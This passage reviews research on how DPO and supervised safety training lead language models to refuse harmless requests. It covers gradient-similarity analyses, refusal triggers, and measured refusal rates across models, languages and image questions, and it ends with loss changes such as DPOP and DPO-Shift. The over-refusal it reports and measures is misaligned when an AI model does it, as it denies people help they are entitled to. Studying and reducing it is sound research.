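Under DPO, a pair contributes less and less to the gradient as its margin $M$ grows. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* summed each pair's gradient factor, $\sigma(-\beta M)$, during general preference training. After one epoch, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% to 12% of the total. After three, they held 52% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44% for Mistral-7B. Easy pairs with stock refusals would probably stop contributing early, which would limit how far their shared part can grow.

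Varying the refusals should also shrink the shared part. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) proposes longer refusals that include the information needed to decide whether to decline, together with different weights for the malicious examples.

### Refusing everything

If every chosen answer is a refusal, a model can reach a low loss by refusing everything. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a margin of 100 on every training pair gives a loss of about 0.00005. The loss is the same whether the model refuses only harmful prompts or every prompt, because the training data contain no harmless prompts.

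*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* identifies which of these solutions training reaches in a linearised model. If some change to the parameters can satisfy every pair, long DPO training approaches the direction that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for a change of a given size. For refusals, suppose the change in a prompt's refusal margin is the sum of three trainable numbers: one that applies to every prompt, one only to prompts with dangerous-looking words, and one only to prompts that are really harmful. The table gives the resulting changes, scaled so that the smallest margin in training is 1.

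| Training pairs | Harmful prompts | Harmless, dangerous-looking | Ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal over harmful answer only | +1 | +0.67 | +0.33 |
| Plus helpful answer over refusal on ordinary prompts | +1 | 0 | -1 |
| Plus the same on dangerous-looking prompts | +1 | -1 | -1 |

Training on harmful prompts alone changes the three numbers equally, so ordinary prompts get a third of the push toward refusal that harmful prompts get, and harmless prompts that look dangerous get two thirds. The model may still answer these prompts if it strongly preferred to before training. Adding ordinary prompts to the training data protects other ordinary prompts but leaves the dangerous-looking ones where they started. Only pairs built on harmless prompts that look dangerous teach the model to base refusals on real harm.

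Pairs that prefer a helpful answer to a refusal counteract the spread of refusals to harmless requests. A gradient step on such a pair, with prompt $x'$, changes the parameters by $-\eta w\,\delta(x')$, which lowers the refusal margin on $x'$. By the same inner product, the step also lowers the margin on related harmful prompts, so training on too many of these pairs could make the model less safe.

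The CoCoNot project of Brahman and colleagues (2024) is one source of prompts for counterweight pairs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes the project's approach as adding harmless prompts that look toxic, with answers that comply. Adding a refusal to each prompt as the rejected answer completes the pair. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) builds DPO data for models that use external tools. If the necessary tool is missing, the chosen answer states this and the rejected one gives a made-up result. If the tool is available, the chosen answer uses it correctly, and the rejected one can be a needless refusal. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses preference pairs to reduce the over-refusal that often follows SFT on refusals alone.

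Adding harmless prompts to the data does not by itself counteract a model's tendency to refuse. *MCP Safety Training* includes ordinary tool requests, but their rejected answers use the wrong tool, such as one that writes a file instead of reading it. Those pairs teach the model to choose the right tool, but they contain no refusals for training to make less likely.

### Gradient similarity between prompts

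Three studies from 2026 look for the mechanism in real models, but none of them uses a pairwise loss. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* used SFT to train three base models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 toxic prompts with refusals written by GPT-4o. The share of safe answers to harmful prompts rose above 90% for the two larger models and to about 75% for the smallest. At the same time, the refusal rate on harmless prompts that looked toxic rose above 20%.

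Partway through training, the probability of a listed refusal phrase also reached about 10% in the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on one ordinary prompt, a request to describe how a hurricane forms. This model's average over 300 ordinary prompts rose sharply too. In the two larger models, the probability for the hurricane prompt fluctuated only slightly.

To explain the spread, the study compared the gradients of the scores $z$ that the model gives to possible first tokens:

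$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta z(x')\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$$

Each entry of $K$ gives the effect that pushing one token's score on $x$ has on some token's score on $x'$. The overall size of $K$ was high between toxic and toxic-looking prompts and stayed fairly stable during SFT. For one-word answers, however, the effect on the refusal margin depends on only four of its entries:

$$\delta(x')\cdot\delta(x) = K_{\text{I},\text{I}} - K_{\text{I},\text{The}} - K_{\text{The},\text{I}} + K_{\text{The},\text{The}}$$

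The measurements show that training on one kind of prompt can strongly affect the other, but not in which direction, because the overall size of $K$ has no sign.

The remedy, DCR (discernment via contrastive refinement), adds a stage before safety training that takes less than a minute. This stage pushes apart the model's internal states for 500 toxic prompts and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that look toxic. The table compares DCR with ordinary safety SFT and with SFT that includes the same 250 harmless prompts. OKTest has 300 harmless prompts that contain toxic words.

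| Model | Training | OR-Bench prompts answered | OKTest prompts answered | Safe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT | 72% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SFT with harmless prompts | 69% | 76% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DCR, then SFT | 83% | 86% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 34% | 87% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT with harmless prompts | 53% | 85% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DCR, then SFT | 71% | 94% | 94% |
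| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 59% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT with harmless prompts | 59% | 87% | 91% |
| Llama-3-8B | DCR, then SFT | 85% | 92% | 91% |

DCR reduced over-refusal in every model with little loss of safety, though the two larger models then won only about 46% of comparisons with ordinary SFT on general answer quality. The paper's proof that separating internal states reduces gradient similarity wrongly reverses an inequality in one step. However, measured gradient similarity was lower after the contrastive stage, so DCR may still work for the proposed reason.

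### Harmful prompts with concentrated gradients

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, tested whether refusal gradients add up. They took 200 examples of each of three kinds and measured what share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's total squared gradient lay in the ten strongest directions.

| Prompts and answers | Share in ten directions | Share after removing the average gradient |
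|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, refusals | 78% | 59% |
| Harmless prompts, the same refusals | 57% | 32% |
| The same harmless prompts, helpful answers | 29% | 24% |

Replacing helpful answers with refusals nearly doubled the concentration of the gradients, which supports the idea that stock refusals contribute to it. Harmful prompts concentrated the gradients further even with the same set of refusals, so repeated wording explains only part of the concentration.

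The study then derives a condition under which SFT on harmful prompts raises the refusal margin on a harmless one. The average harmful update changes that margin by $\eta(A + R)$, where $A$ comes from the ten strongest directions and $R$ from all the others. If $A > |R|$, a small enough step must raise the margin. Across three models and five epochs, between 70.3% and 83.7% of the harmless but easily refused prompts met this condition.

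The predicted changes correlated only weakly with the actual ones, with rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.37. The analysis therefore explains why many harmless prompts move towards refusal better than it predicts which ones will move most.

Over the whole run, the helpful examples outweighed these updates from the harmful ones. The 500 training examples included 200 ordinary prompts and 100 harmless prompts that models often refuse, all with helpful answers. After SFT, the average refusal margin on held-out prompts of the second kind had dropped from 0.22 to -0.09 for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with similar drops for the other two models.

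The remedy, GOAL, leaves the harmful gradients alone. It takes the gradient for each easily refused prompt and removes the part that lies in the ten refusal directions, then adds a contrastive loss much like DCR's. It may seem odd to remove part of the gradient for a helpful answer. But within those directions, for about 70% to 76% of prompts, the condition

$$s_R(x') \cdot s_C(x') > \|s_C(x')\|^2$$

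held, so a step towards the helpful answer would have raised the refusal even more. This is the condition for a chosen-probability decline under DPO with the helpful answer in the chosen position, although here it applies to only part of the gradient.

| Model | OKTest answered: before, SFT, GOAL | OR-Bench answered: before, SFT, GOAL |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B-it | 64%, 75%, 87% | 62%, 58%, 70% |
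| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 76%, 92%, 97% | 26%, 66%, 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 72%, 94%, 97% | 20%, 59%, 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96%, 97%, 99% | 84%, 86%, 86% |

On the Llama models, most of the improvement came from SFT on data with helpful examples, and GOAL added a smaller amount. On Qwen3-8B, which refused few harmless prompts to begin with, the gains were small. Safety scores on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, were between 0.96 and 0.98 after GOAL.

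Harmless but easily refused prompts made up 20% of the training data here, and about 1% in the DCR experiment that added them to SFT. The smaller share may explain why these prompts helped less in the DCR experiment, although that experiment also started from base models rather than chat models that already refused too much.

Chen, Hao and colleagues also tried halving the weight of the harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat then answered 97% of OKTest instead of 92%, but its safety score on JailbreakBench fell from 0.96 to 0.86.

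### Harmless wording in harmful requests

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, looked in the prompts for the cause of refusals to harmless requests. A harmful request usually contains harmless parts, such as "can you help me" or "create a video", and training pairs those with a refusal too. These harmless parts are the paper's "refusal triggers".

To isolate them, GPT-4o rewrote harmful training prompts without the harmful intent. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve them legally. GPT-4o also wrote versions that were increasingly unlike the original. The table shows how often a Llama-3 model previously trained not to refuse declined these harmless requests after SFT.

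| Harmless request | Before SFT | Refusals only | Helpful answers given 80% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt with the harm removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Most distant rewording | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

When the training data contained only refusals, the model refused nearly every request in this test, as expected if it had learned the shortcut. The results with helpful answers added to the data are better evidence for triggers, because the model refused less often as the wording of requests became less like the training prompts.

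The remedy is to pair the rewritten prompts with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a dataset of general instructions. The results below are for the same Llama-3 model after SFT.

| Measure | Before | Alpaca examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
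| Refusals of database questions (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refusals of general questions (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refusals of OR-Bench's hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Attack success rate on SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A small number of examples that closely matched the harmful prompts reduced refusals far more than a large number of ordinary ones. Every refusal rate was still above its starting point, however, and attack success rose somewhat. When the researchers reworded the matched examples to be less like the harmful prompts, refusals on Koala rose again, to between 55% and 60%.

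These results match the three-number example for dangerous-looking prompts but not for mathematics, which ordinary examples should have protected against refusals. School mathematics may be too different from Alpaca's instructions for those examples to help. The refusal rates here also come from a search for stock phrases, which can miscount refusals.

### What carries over to a pairwise loss

The main objection to using these studies is that none of them trained on preference pairs. DCR and GOAL used only SFT for safety training. Xue and colleagues also tried SFT on refusals that follow a short affirmative opening, and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. Reinforcement learning with Alpaca data raised refusals on the hard part of OR-Bench from 16.8% to 98.5%, so over-refusal isn't confined to SFT. However, these experiments didn't test DPO.

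The similarity between prompts should carry over best because it is a property of the model, not the loss. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) provides related evidence without retraining. Adding a refusal direction to a model's internal states raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together, and the gap between the two rates was widest when the direction was added at intermediate strengths.

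GOAL's concentration result applies only partly to DPO, because it covers the refusal gradient $s_R(x)$, while a DPO step follows $s_R(x) - s_C(x)$. Harmful answers vary much more than stock refusals, so their gradients are probably less concentrated and would add up less strongly.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* suggests that subtracting the rejected answer can reduce interference between datasets. On GPT-2 models, its measure of interference was 11 to 35 times lower for DPO than for SFT, because contributions from tokens shared by the two answers cancel. Some of that difference may be a matter of scale, since the DPO vectors include the factor $\beta$ and the SFT vectors do not. A $\beta$ of 0.1 would by itself account for a factor of 10. According to the paper, the cancellation disappears when the two answers have nothing in common, and a refusal usually shares little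 with the harmful answer in its pair.

Training against the rejected answer can also spread refusals in a way that SFT on refusals does not. Instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet share many words with instructions for someone who has lost the key to their own. Lowering the probability of the harmful answer may therefore lower that of the helpful one, raising the refusal margin on the harmless request. The model still might not refuse, because the probability could move to a different helpful answer or, if the squeezing effect dominates, to whichever answer was already most likely.

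DPO may also have the opposite effect because, unlike SFT, it can lower its loss without making the refusal any more likely. Which effect is larger would depend on the data and on $\beta$. In their study of DPO's two halves, Wang and colleagues suggest that the push against rejected answers may help DPO generalise beyond its training prompts, but they did not measure refusals. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* adds that analysing single steps is often enough for SFT, while DPO requires tracking how effects build up over many examples and epochs.

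Li and colleagues reported, without giving figures, that DPO led to over-refusal when humans wrote the refusals but not when the model wrote them itself. This is the closest direct evidence from DPO. The human-written refusals were improbable under the model, so their score vectors $s_R(x)$ were probably longer, which would increase their effect on other prompts.

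## Refusal rates measured after DPO and after supervised training

Several studies have measured refusals before and after DPO, with conflicting results on whether it makes models refuse too much. Even with the same training data, DPO raised refusals of harmless prompts in some models and lowered them in others. DPO usually follows SFT, so the most useful comparison is between an SFT model and the same model after DPO.

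### Five models in Arabic

Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026) give the most detailed comparison in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*. They trained two models built mainly for Arabic (ALLaM-7B and Fanar-1-9B) and three multilingual ones. Their test set, AraSafe, has 10,823 benign and 1,254 harmful prompts written by people. They used a classifier, Qwen3Guard, to label whether each answer was a refusal.

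The model went through SFT on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, then one epoch of DPO on 20,000 pairs with $\beta$ at 0.1. In half of the pairs, the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was harmful. The other half used harmless prompts and came in two versions. The preferred answer was helpful in both, but the rejected answer was another helpful answer in one version and a refusal in the other. Each cell gives the percentage of benign prompts refused, then the percentage of harmful prompts refused.

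| Model | After SFT | DPO, helpful over helpful | DPO, helpful over refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 16.5 / 92.3 | 17.3 / 88.0 | 16.3 / 88.1 |
| Fanar-1-9B | 14.0 / 90.0 | 30.1 / 97.2 | no direct measurement |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.0 / 92.8 | 28.3 / 94.5 | 31.3 / 96.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 / 92.8 | 17.8 / 85.7 | 17.9 / 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 / 92.4 | 14.7 / 90.3 | 13.8 / 89.4 |

DPO increased over-refusal in Fanar and Llama, reduced it in both Qwen models and hardly changed it in ALLaM. After DPO, Llama refused about 42 more harmful prompts but also about 1,000 more benign ones, which raised its over-refusal rate from 22.0% to 31.3%.

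More surprisingly, ALLaM and both Qwen models refused fewer harmful prompts after DPO, although the training data included 10,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was harmful. Under both accounts of displacement, a model that already refuses should refuse more after training on such pairs. The drop also appeared when the pairs for harmless prompts contained no refusals, so training the models not to refuse harmless prompts does not fully explain it.

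Zbib and colleagues don't report log-probabilities, so it is unclear whether the chosen refusals became less probable. They picked each SFT model for its results on the same test prompts, which may make SFT look slightly better than it is. However, when they retrained the selected SFT models with other random seeds, refusal of harmful prompts varied by only about a point. The drops in ALLaM and Qwen2.5-3B were much larger than that, but the drop in Qwen2.5-7B was not.

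A model can refuse less often without causing more harm. Human reviewers examined 44 answers that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt. They judged 25 of them harmful, and the other 19 were partial refusals, confused answers or safe redirections.

Using refusals as the rejected answers on harmless prompts had little effect on over-refusal. Compared with the other version of DPO, it changed the refusal rate on benign prompts by a percentage point or less in three models and raised it by 3 points in Llama. This may be because the general-purpose prompts in these pairs were too unlike the benign AraSafe prompts that the models tended to refuse.

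### Fluency in Hausa

DPO appears to solve over-refusal but reduce fluency in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026). The study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on preference pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF translated into Hausa, a West African language. People corrected 3,000 of the machine translations, and another 7,000 were left uncorrected. Gemini judged the answers to 500 harmful and 200 benign prompts.

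| Training | Benign prompts refused | Helpfulness on benign prompts | Language quality on harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| SFT, 3,000 examples | 0.405 | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| SFT then DPO, 3,000 examples | 0.110 | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 0.245 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| SFT then DPO, 10,000 examples | 0.110 | 0.235 | 0.036 |

The quality score counts a high rating as 1, a medium rating as 0.5 and a low rating as 0. All five models had a refusal rate of 1.000 on harmful prompts, but Gemini rated the language of 94% to 95% of the DPO models' answers as low quality. Lemofouet and colleagues conclude that the model learns when to refuse from DPO and how to do so fluently from SFT.

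DPO rewards only the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, so this result could occur if training shifted probability from fluent refusals to garbled text outside the pairs. But the study reports neither log-probabilities nor $\beta$, and its examples suggest another explanation. When asked how to steal candles from a shop, the DPO models produced muddled sentences about the shop instead of refusing, much as the untrained model did. The judge is instructed to count any harmless answer as safe, and the study counts every safe answer as a refusal, so muddled answers like these could count as refusals.

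The DPO models resemble the untrained model in other ways too. The DPO model trained on 3,000 examples scores almost the same as the untrained model in every column of the table. When asked in Hausa what *dahu* (a millet dish) is, the untrained model and both DPO models switched to Chinese after the first word, while both SFT models answered in Hausa. Displacement is unlikely to bring back the untrained model's particular mistakes, though it could make a model's text worse. The effects of SFT may have been lost before or during DPO, for example because the trainers did not load the weights that SFT had added.

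Measuring the log-probability of the same fluent refusals under all three models would help settle this. If it were much lower after DPO than in the untrained model, displacement would be a good explanation. If the two were about equal, the SFT stage would probably have been lost.

In most of the 7,000 uncorrected pairs, both answers were safe. Razin and colleagues found that training on pairs of two refusals can sharply reduce refusals of harmful requests, but this study could hardly have detected such a drop because its measure gave a perfect score even to a model that could barely write Hausa.

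### Refusals across training stages

Some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage refusals increase. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Of the 864 questions, 29 concerned topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people. Another model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, was used to classify whether each answer was a refusal to choose a point on the survey's scale.

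OLMo-32B refused 9.3% of the sensitive questions after SFT, 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after a final stage of reinforcement learning, so DPO accounts for about a third of the total increase. The gap between its refusal rates on sensitive and benign questions also grew at each stage, as it did in the smaller OLMo model and in Tulu-3.

This trend is weaker evidence about the DPO loss than the Arabic comparison, because each stage also adds new training data. The preference data may have rewarded refusals on these topics, and SFT on the same chosen answers might then have raised refusals too. Training also varied between developers. Among 17 models of known size, size had no clear relation to the gap between sensitive and benign questions, and GPT-5 had almost no gap.

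Zahraei and colleagues also estimated what the models would have answered if they had not refused. They took the probabilities of only the valid survey answers at the first token of a refusal and calculated the average answer these implied. On sensitive questions, this average matched the human survey results slightly better than the answers the models gave when they did not refuse (0.718 compared with 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match). The refused and answered questions were different, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the models evidently kept information about the answers they refused to give, and they gave those answers when the researchers removed an internal refusal direction.

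### Refusing when an image lacks the answer

Many harmless questions still call for a refusal. For example, a user may ask why the elephants in a photograph have gathered by the water when the photograph doesn't show the reason. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three vision-language models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 questions of this kind. The table shows the percentage of questions refused, as judged by Qwen3.5. Figures in parentheses are the percentages of responses that used refusal language but also tried to answer.

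| Model | Before | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 (1.8) | 87.7 (27.9) | 83.9 (33.2) | 40.4 (2.1) | 20.0 (2.8) |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 (1.6) | 90.3 (17.1) | 87.3 (13.4) | 31.1 (1.0) | 27.7 (1.7) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 (2.4) | 94.9 (17.7) | 94.2 (22.3) | 88.7 (24.1) | 38.9 (2.6) |

SFT and ORPO, which raise the refusal's probability directly, brought every model to a refusal rate of at least 83.9%. DPO and SimPO usually produced much lower rates. This is expected, because their losses depend only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, and a model can satisfy them without making any refusal likely. For the two InternVL3 models, DPO did no better than instructing the untrained models to refuse when the image lacked enough evidence, which raised their refusal rates to 40.9% and 65.4%.

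Mixed responses were common wherever training had raised refusals to more than 80%, not only after DPO. These models may have learned to word a refusal more thoroughly than they learned to withhold the answer, much like the safety-trained models whose refusals depend on the first few words of the response.

DPO can work much better on the same kind of question. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025), whose paper *MoHoBench* supplied the questions, ran their own training on the slightly older InternVL2.5 models. In the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the refusal rate from 13.1% to 96.9%, and SFT raised it to 95.7%. In the 2-billion-parameter model, DPO raised it from 14.3% to 89.5%, and SFT raised it to 98.7%. A loss that depends only on the margin can therefore train a model to refuse, but it does not do so reliably.

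Zhu and colleagues took the chosen answers from GPT-4o and o1 and the rejected ones from models they had evaluated on the benchmark. *More is Less* found that a similar mix, with GPT-4o's answers preferred to the model's own, led to poor safety. The results may differ because GPT-4o and o1 were instructed to answer honestly in Zhu and colleagues' work, so the preferred answers should nearly always have been right. This supports the earlier suggestion that wrong labels partly caused the poor safety in *More is Less*, but the tasks are too different to confirm it.

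On a scale from 1 to 10, GPT-4o scored the two InternVL2.5 models' reasons for refusing at 4.9 and 6.8 after DPO, but at 3.3 and 3.6 after SFT. The pattern in Hausa was the opposite, so DPO does not always lead to poorly written refusals. But the models' answers as a whole were less helpful after DPO, scoring 3.7 and 4.7, compared with about 6.9 after SFT.

### "I don't know" as the chosen answer

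Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work from 2024, including a method called R-Tuning, that taught models to say "I don't know" when they lacked the knowledge to answer. Preference pairs for this purpose usually reject an invented answer, but in unlearning the rejected answer can be true. If training then lowers the probability of both the true answer and "I don't know", a false answer may become more likely.

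Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Distinguishable Deletion*. They group DPO with methods that suppress particular answers and say that such methods do not control where the lost probability goes. In their view, this explains why models sometimes produce gibberish or invented facts after unlearning. Like the squeezing account, the argument applies best to methods that only push an answer down, whereas DPO also pushes the chosen answer up.

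Much of the evidence that seems to concern preference training on "I don't know" comes from supervised training. In Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), *R-TOFU*, "preference optimization" means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PO}} = \mathcal{L}(D_r) + \mathcal{L}(D_f^{\text{idk}})$$

Here $D_r$ contains examples the model should remember, and $D_f^{\text{idk}}$ contains questions it should forget, with their answers replaced by "I don't know". Both terms are ordinary SFT losses with no rejected answer, so the results provide no evidence about how a preference margin behaves.

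Yoon and colleagues studied the effect of a refusal's form in a model that reasons before it answers, which they trained using questions about fictitious authors. One kind of target replaced the reasoning with a short refusal, another changed only the final answer, and a third contained coherent reasoning that reached no conclusion. The third gave the best balance between forgetting the answers and keeping general ability. Forgetting could still be superficial, because models that seemed to have forgotten an answer sometimes gave it when the researchers made them skip their reasoning.

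### The form of the refusal and the harm in the request

These results suggest that the weaknesses of each loss come from the form of the target, not from harm in the request. DPO did worse than SFT on unanswerable questions about photographs, which involved nothing dangerous. Some responses to those questions also declined and then answered, a counterpart to refusals that depend on their opening words.

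Unlearning could provide a cleaner test because the same refusals can be used as targets for different kinds of prompt. *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) trains on stock lines such as "I'm unfamiliar with that topic" for prompts about fictitious authors and on lines about legal restrictions for harmful prompts. An experimenter could instead use the same refusals for both, with rejected answers of similar length and starting probability. Any remaining difference in how the refusals' probabilities changed would then have to come from the prompts or the content of the rejected answers.

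How far refusals spread seems to depend on what the prompts have in common. None of the 12 models that Suresh and colleagues trained refused any of 176 requests to describe an image, even when they refused over 90% of the unanswerable questions. But those requests are easy to tell apart from the questions, and the study did not test answerable questions that closely resembled the unanswerable ones, where over-refusal would be more likely.

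### Why the studies disagree

Models with similar refusal rates can respond differently to DPO. After SFT, the Arabic versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-3B refused almost the same share of benign prompts (22.0% and 22.6%) and exactly the same share of harmful ones. DPO on the same pairs then raised Llama's refusals of benign prompts by 9 points and lowered Qwen's by 5. Llama's results also varied widely between runs. Two runs gave benign refusal rates of 29.5% and 74.8%, although their data differed only in file order and the trainer reshuffled the file anyway.

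The share of harmless examples can matter more than whether the trainer uses SFT or DPO. When Zbib and colleagues used SFT on refusals alone, ALLaM, Fanar and Llama refused at least 96% of benign prompts after 10 updates, or 320 examples. In the four models they tested with both mixtures, cutting refusals from 30% to 5% of the SFT data lowered benign refusals by 10 to 13 percentage points, though the amount of training may also have differed between these runs. They did not try DPO on refusal pairs alone, so it is unclear whether that would also make models refuse nearly all benign prompts.

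These studies provide little evidence about the effect of $\beta$. The Arabic runs all used 0.1, and pairs saturate later at that value than at the 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used. A low $\beta$ therefore gives a refusal more time to become established, but also to spread to other prompts. The learning rate also affects both outcomes. In the Arabic study it was 20 times lower for DPO than for SFT, which may be one reason DPO changed most of the models only moderately.

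The studies also count refusals differently. Zhu and colleagues include indirect ones, such as an answer that calls the question complex and takes no position, while Suresh and colleagues count hedged answers as attempts to answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) searches for phrases and single words, including "sorry", "unclear" and "No" at the start of a sentence, so it could count a correct "No" as a refusal. The paper therefore checks the results with a judge model on 4,000 responses. The XSTest figures for DOOR probably mix harmful prompts with harmless ones, which is a separate problem.

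The judge's errors can be as large as the effects under study. When people checked 300 of the Arabic answers, Qwen3Guard agreed with their final labels 88.7% of the time. On a balanced subset of those answers, Qwen3Guard's labels gave refusal rates of 16.7% on benign prompts and 82.0% on harmful ones, while the human labels gave 23.3% and 76.7%. Using the same judge before and after DPO removes some of this error, unless DPO changes how the model words its refusals.

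## Changes to the loss or the data that protect the refusal

A trainer can protect the chosen refusal by changing how the loss weights the two score vectors, or by choosing pairs whose score vectors conflict less. In the earlier example, the refusal's score vector has length 2, the harmful answer's has length 5, and the cosine between them is 0.5. If the rejected weight is a fraction $f$ of the chosen weight, one step changes the refusal's log-probability by $4 - 5f$ and the harmful answer's by $5 - 25f$, in units of the step size times the chosen weight.

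| Rejected weight / chosen weight | Refusal | Harmful answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | -1 | -20 | +19 |
| 0.95 | -0.75 | -18.75 | +18 |
| 0.8 | 0 | -15 | +15 |
| 0.4 | +2 | -5 | +7 |
| 0.2 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 0.05 | +3.75 | +3.75 | 0 |

The refusal gains probability only if the weight on the rejected answer is less than 0.8 times the weight on the chosen answer. At a ratio of 0.8, the margin grows about a fifth more slowly than under DPO. If the ratio is below 0.2, the harmful answer gains probability too.

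### Adding a supervised term

The oldest remedy adds the SFT loss on the chosen answer, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The chosen weight becomes $\beta\sigma(-\beta M) + \alpha$, and the rejected weight stays at $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an $\alpha$ between 0.0125 and 0.2 makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely at the start of training. As the margin $M$ grows, the rejected weight shrinks, and so does the suitable range of $\alpha$. At a margin of 30, that range is about 0.001 to 0.019, so a constant that works at the start may be too large later.

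*Rethinking DPO* similarly objects that training increasingly resembles SFT as the margin grows. The paper plots the loss against the probabilities of the two answers. An $\alpha$ of 0.1 or less hardly changed the shape of DPO's loss, 1 worked well, and 10 favoured moving far from the reference model. These plots treat the two probabilities as independent, but in a real network the score vectors link them, so the best $\alpha$ will vary between models and pairs.

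DPO-Positive (DPOP), which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen answer is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta[z_+ - z_- - \lambda\max(0, -z_+)]\big)$$

As before, $z_+$ and $z_-$ are the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers relative to the reference model. While $z_+$ is negative, the weight on the chosen answer is $1+\lambda$ times the weight on the rejected one, so a $\lambda$ of 0.25 would stop any further decline in the example. *Rethinking DPO* argues that training can still bring the loss close to its minimum by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, without making the chosen answer likely.

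The paper's alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected answer's probability in the loss with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities, weighted $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. For a single pair, if every step lowers the loss, the chosen answer always keeps at least $1-\lambda$ of its starting probability. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, its log-probability could fall by at most 0.69, far less than the average drop in the SORRY-Bench experiment. The mixture also weakens the push against the harmful answer. At the same $\lambda$, the rejected weight starts at half the chosen weight and drops to 0.2 of it once the harmful answer has lost three quarters of its probability. In the example, the harmful answer's probability would then stop falling.

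Among remedies that change the weights, the supervised term has the best evidence on refusals. Adding it prevented the drop in refusals in Razin and colleagues' SORRY-Bench experiment. DOOR and ORPO, which also train directly on the refusal, did well against attacks, though their results may have other causes.

### DPO-Shift

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, lower the rejected weight instead. They multiply the rejected answer's term by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

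$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta z_+ - f\beta z_-\big)$$

The rejected weight is then $f$ times the chosen one. They prove that, compared with a DPO step, the chosen answer's log-probability changes by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(s_+ \cdot s_-)$, and a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive changes by an extra amount proportional to $(1-f)(s_+ \cdot s_- - \|s_-\|^2)$. In the example, each reduction of 0.1 in $f$ adds 0.5 to the change in the refusal's log-probability and subtracts 2 from the change in the margin.

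The theorem compares the result with DPO, not with the starting model. Yang and colleagues recommend values of $f$ close to 1, and at 0.95 the refusal in the example would still lose probability. But after they trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback for a whole run, its perplexity on held-out chosen answers was much lower with $f$ at 0.95 (4.5) than with DPO (19.0). One likely reason is that if both answers lose the same amount $t$ of log-probability, DPO's margin stays the same, but $z_+ - f z_-$ falls by $(1-f)t$, which raises the loss. With $f$ above 1, a joint decline would lower the loss, which may explain why a run at 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

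On MT-Bench, a test of general conversation scored from 1 to 10, moderate values of $f$ did about as well as DPO or slightly better, and low values did worse.

| Model | SFT | DPO | $f = 0.95$ | $f = 0.9$ | $f = 0.8$ | $f = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 5.64 | 6.51 | 6.44 | 6.74 | 6.73 | 6.12 |
| Qwen 2-7B | 5.88 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 6.73 | 6.87 | 6.15 |

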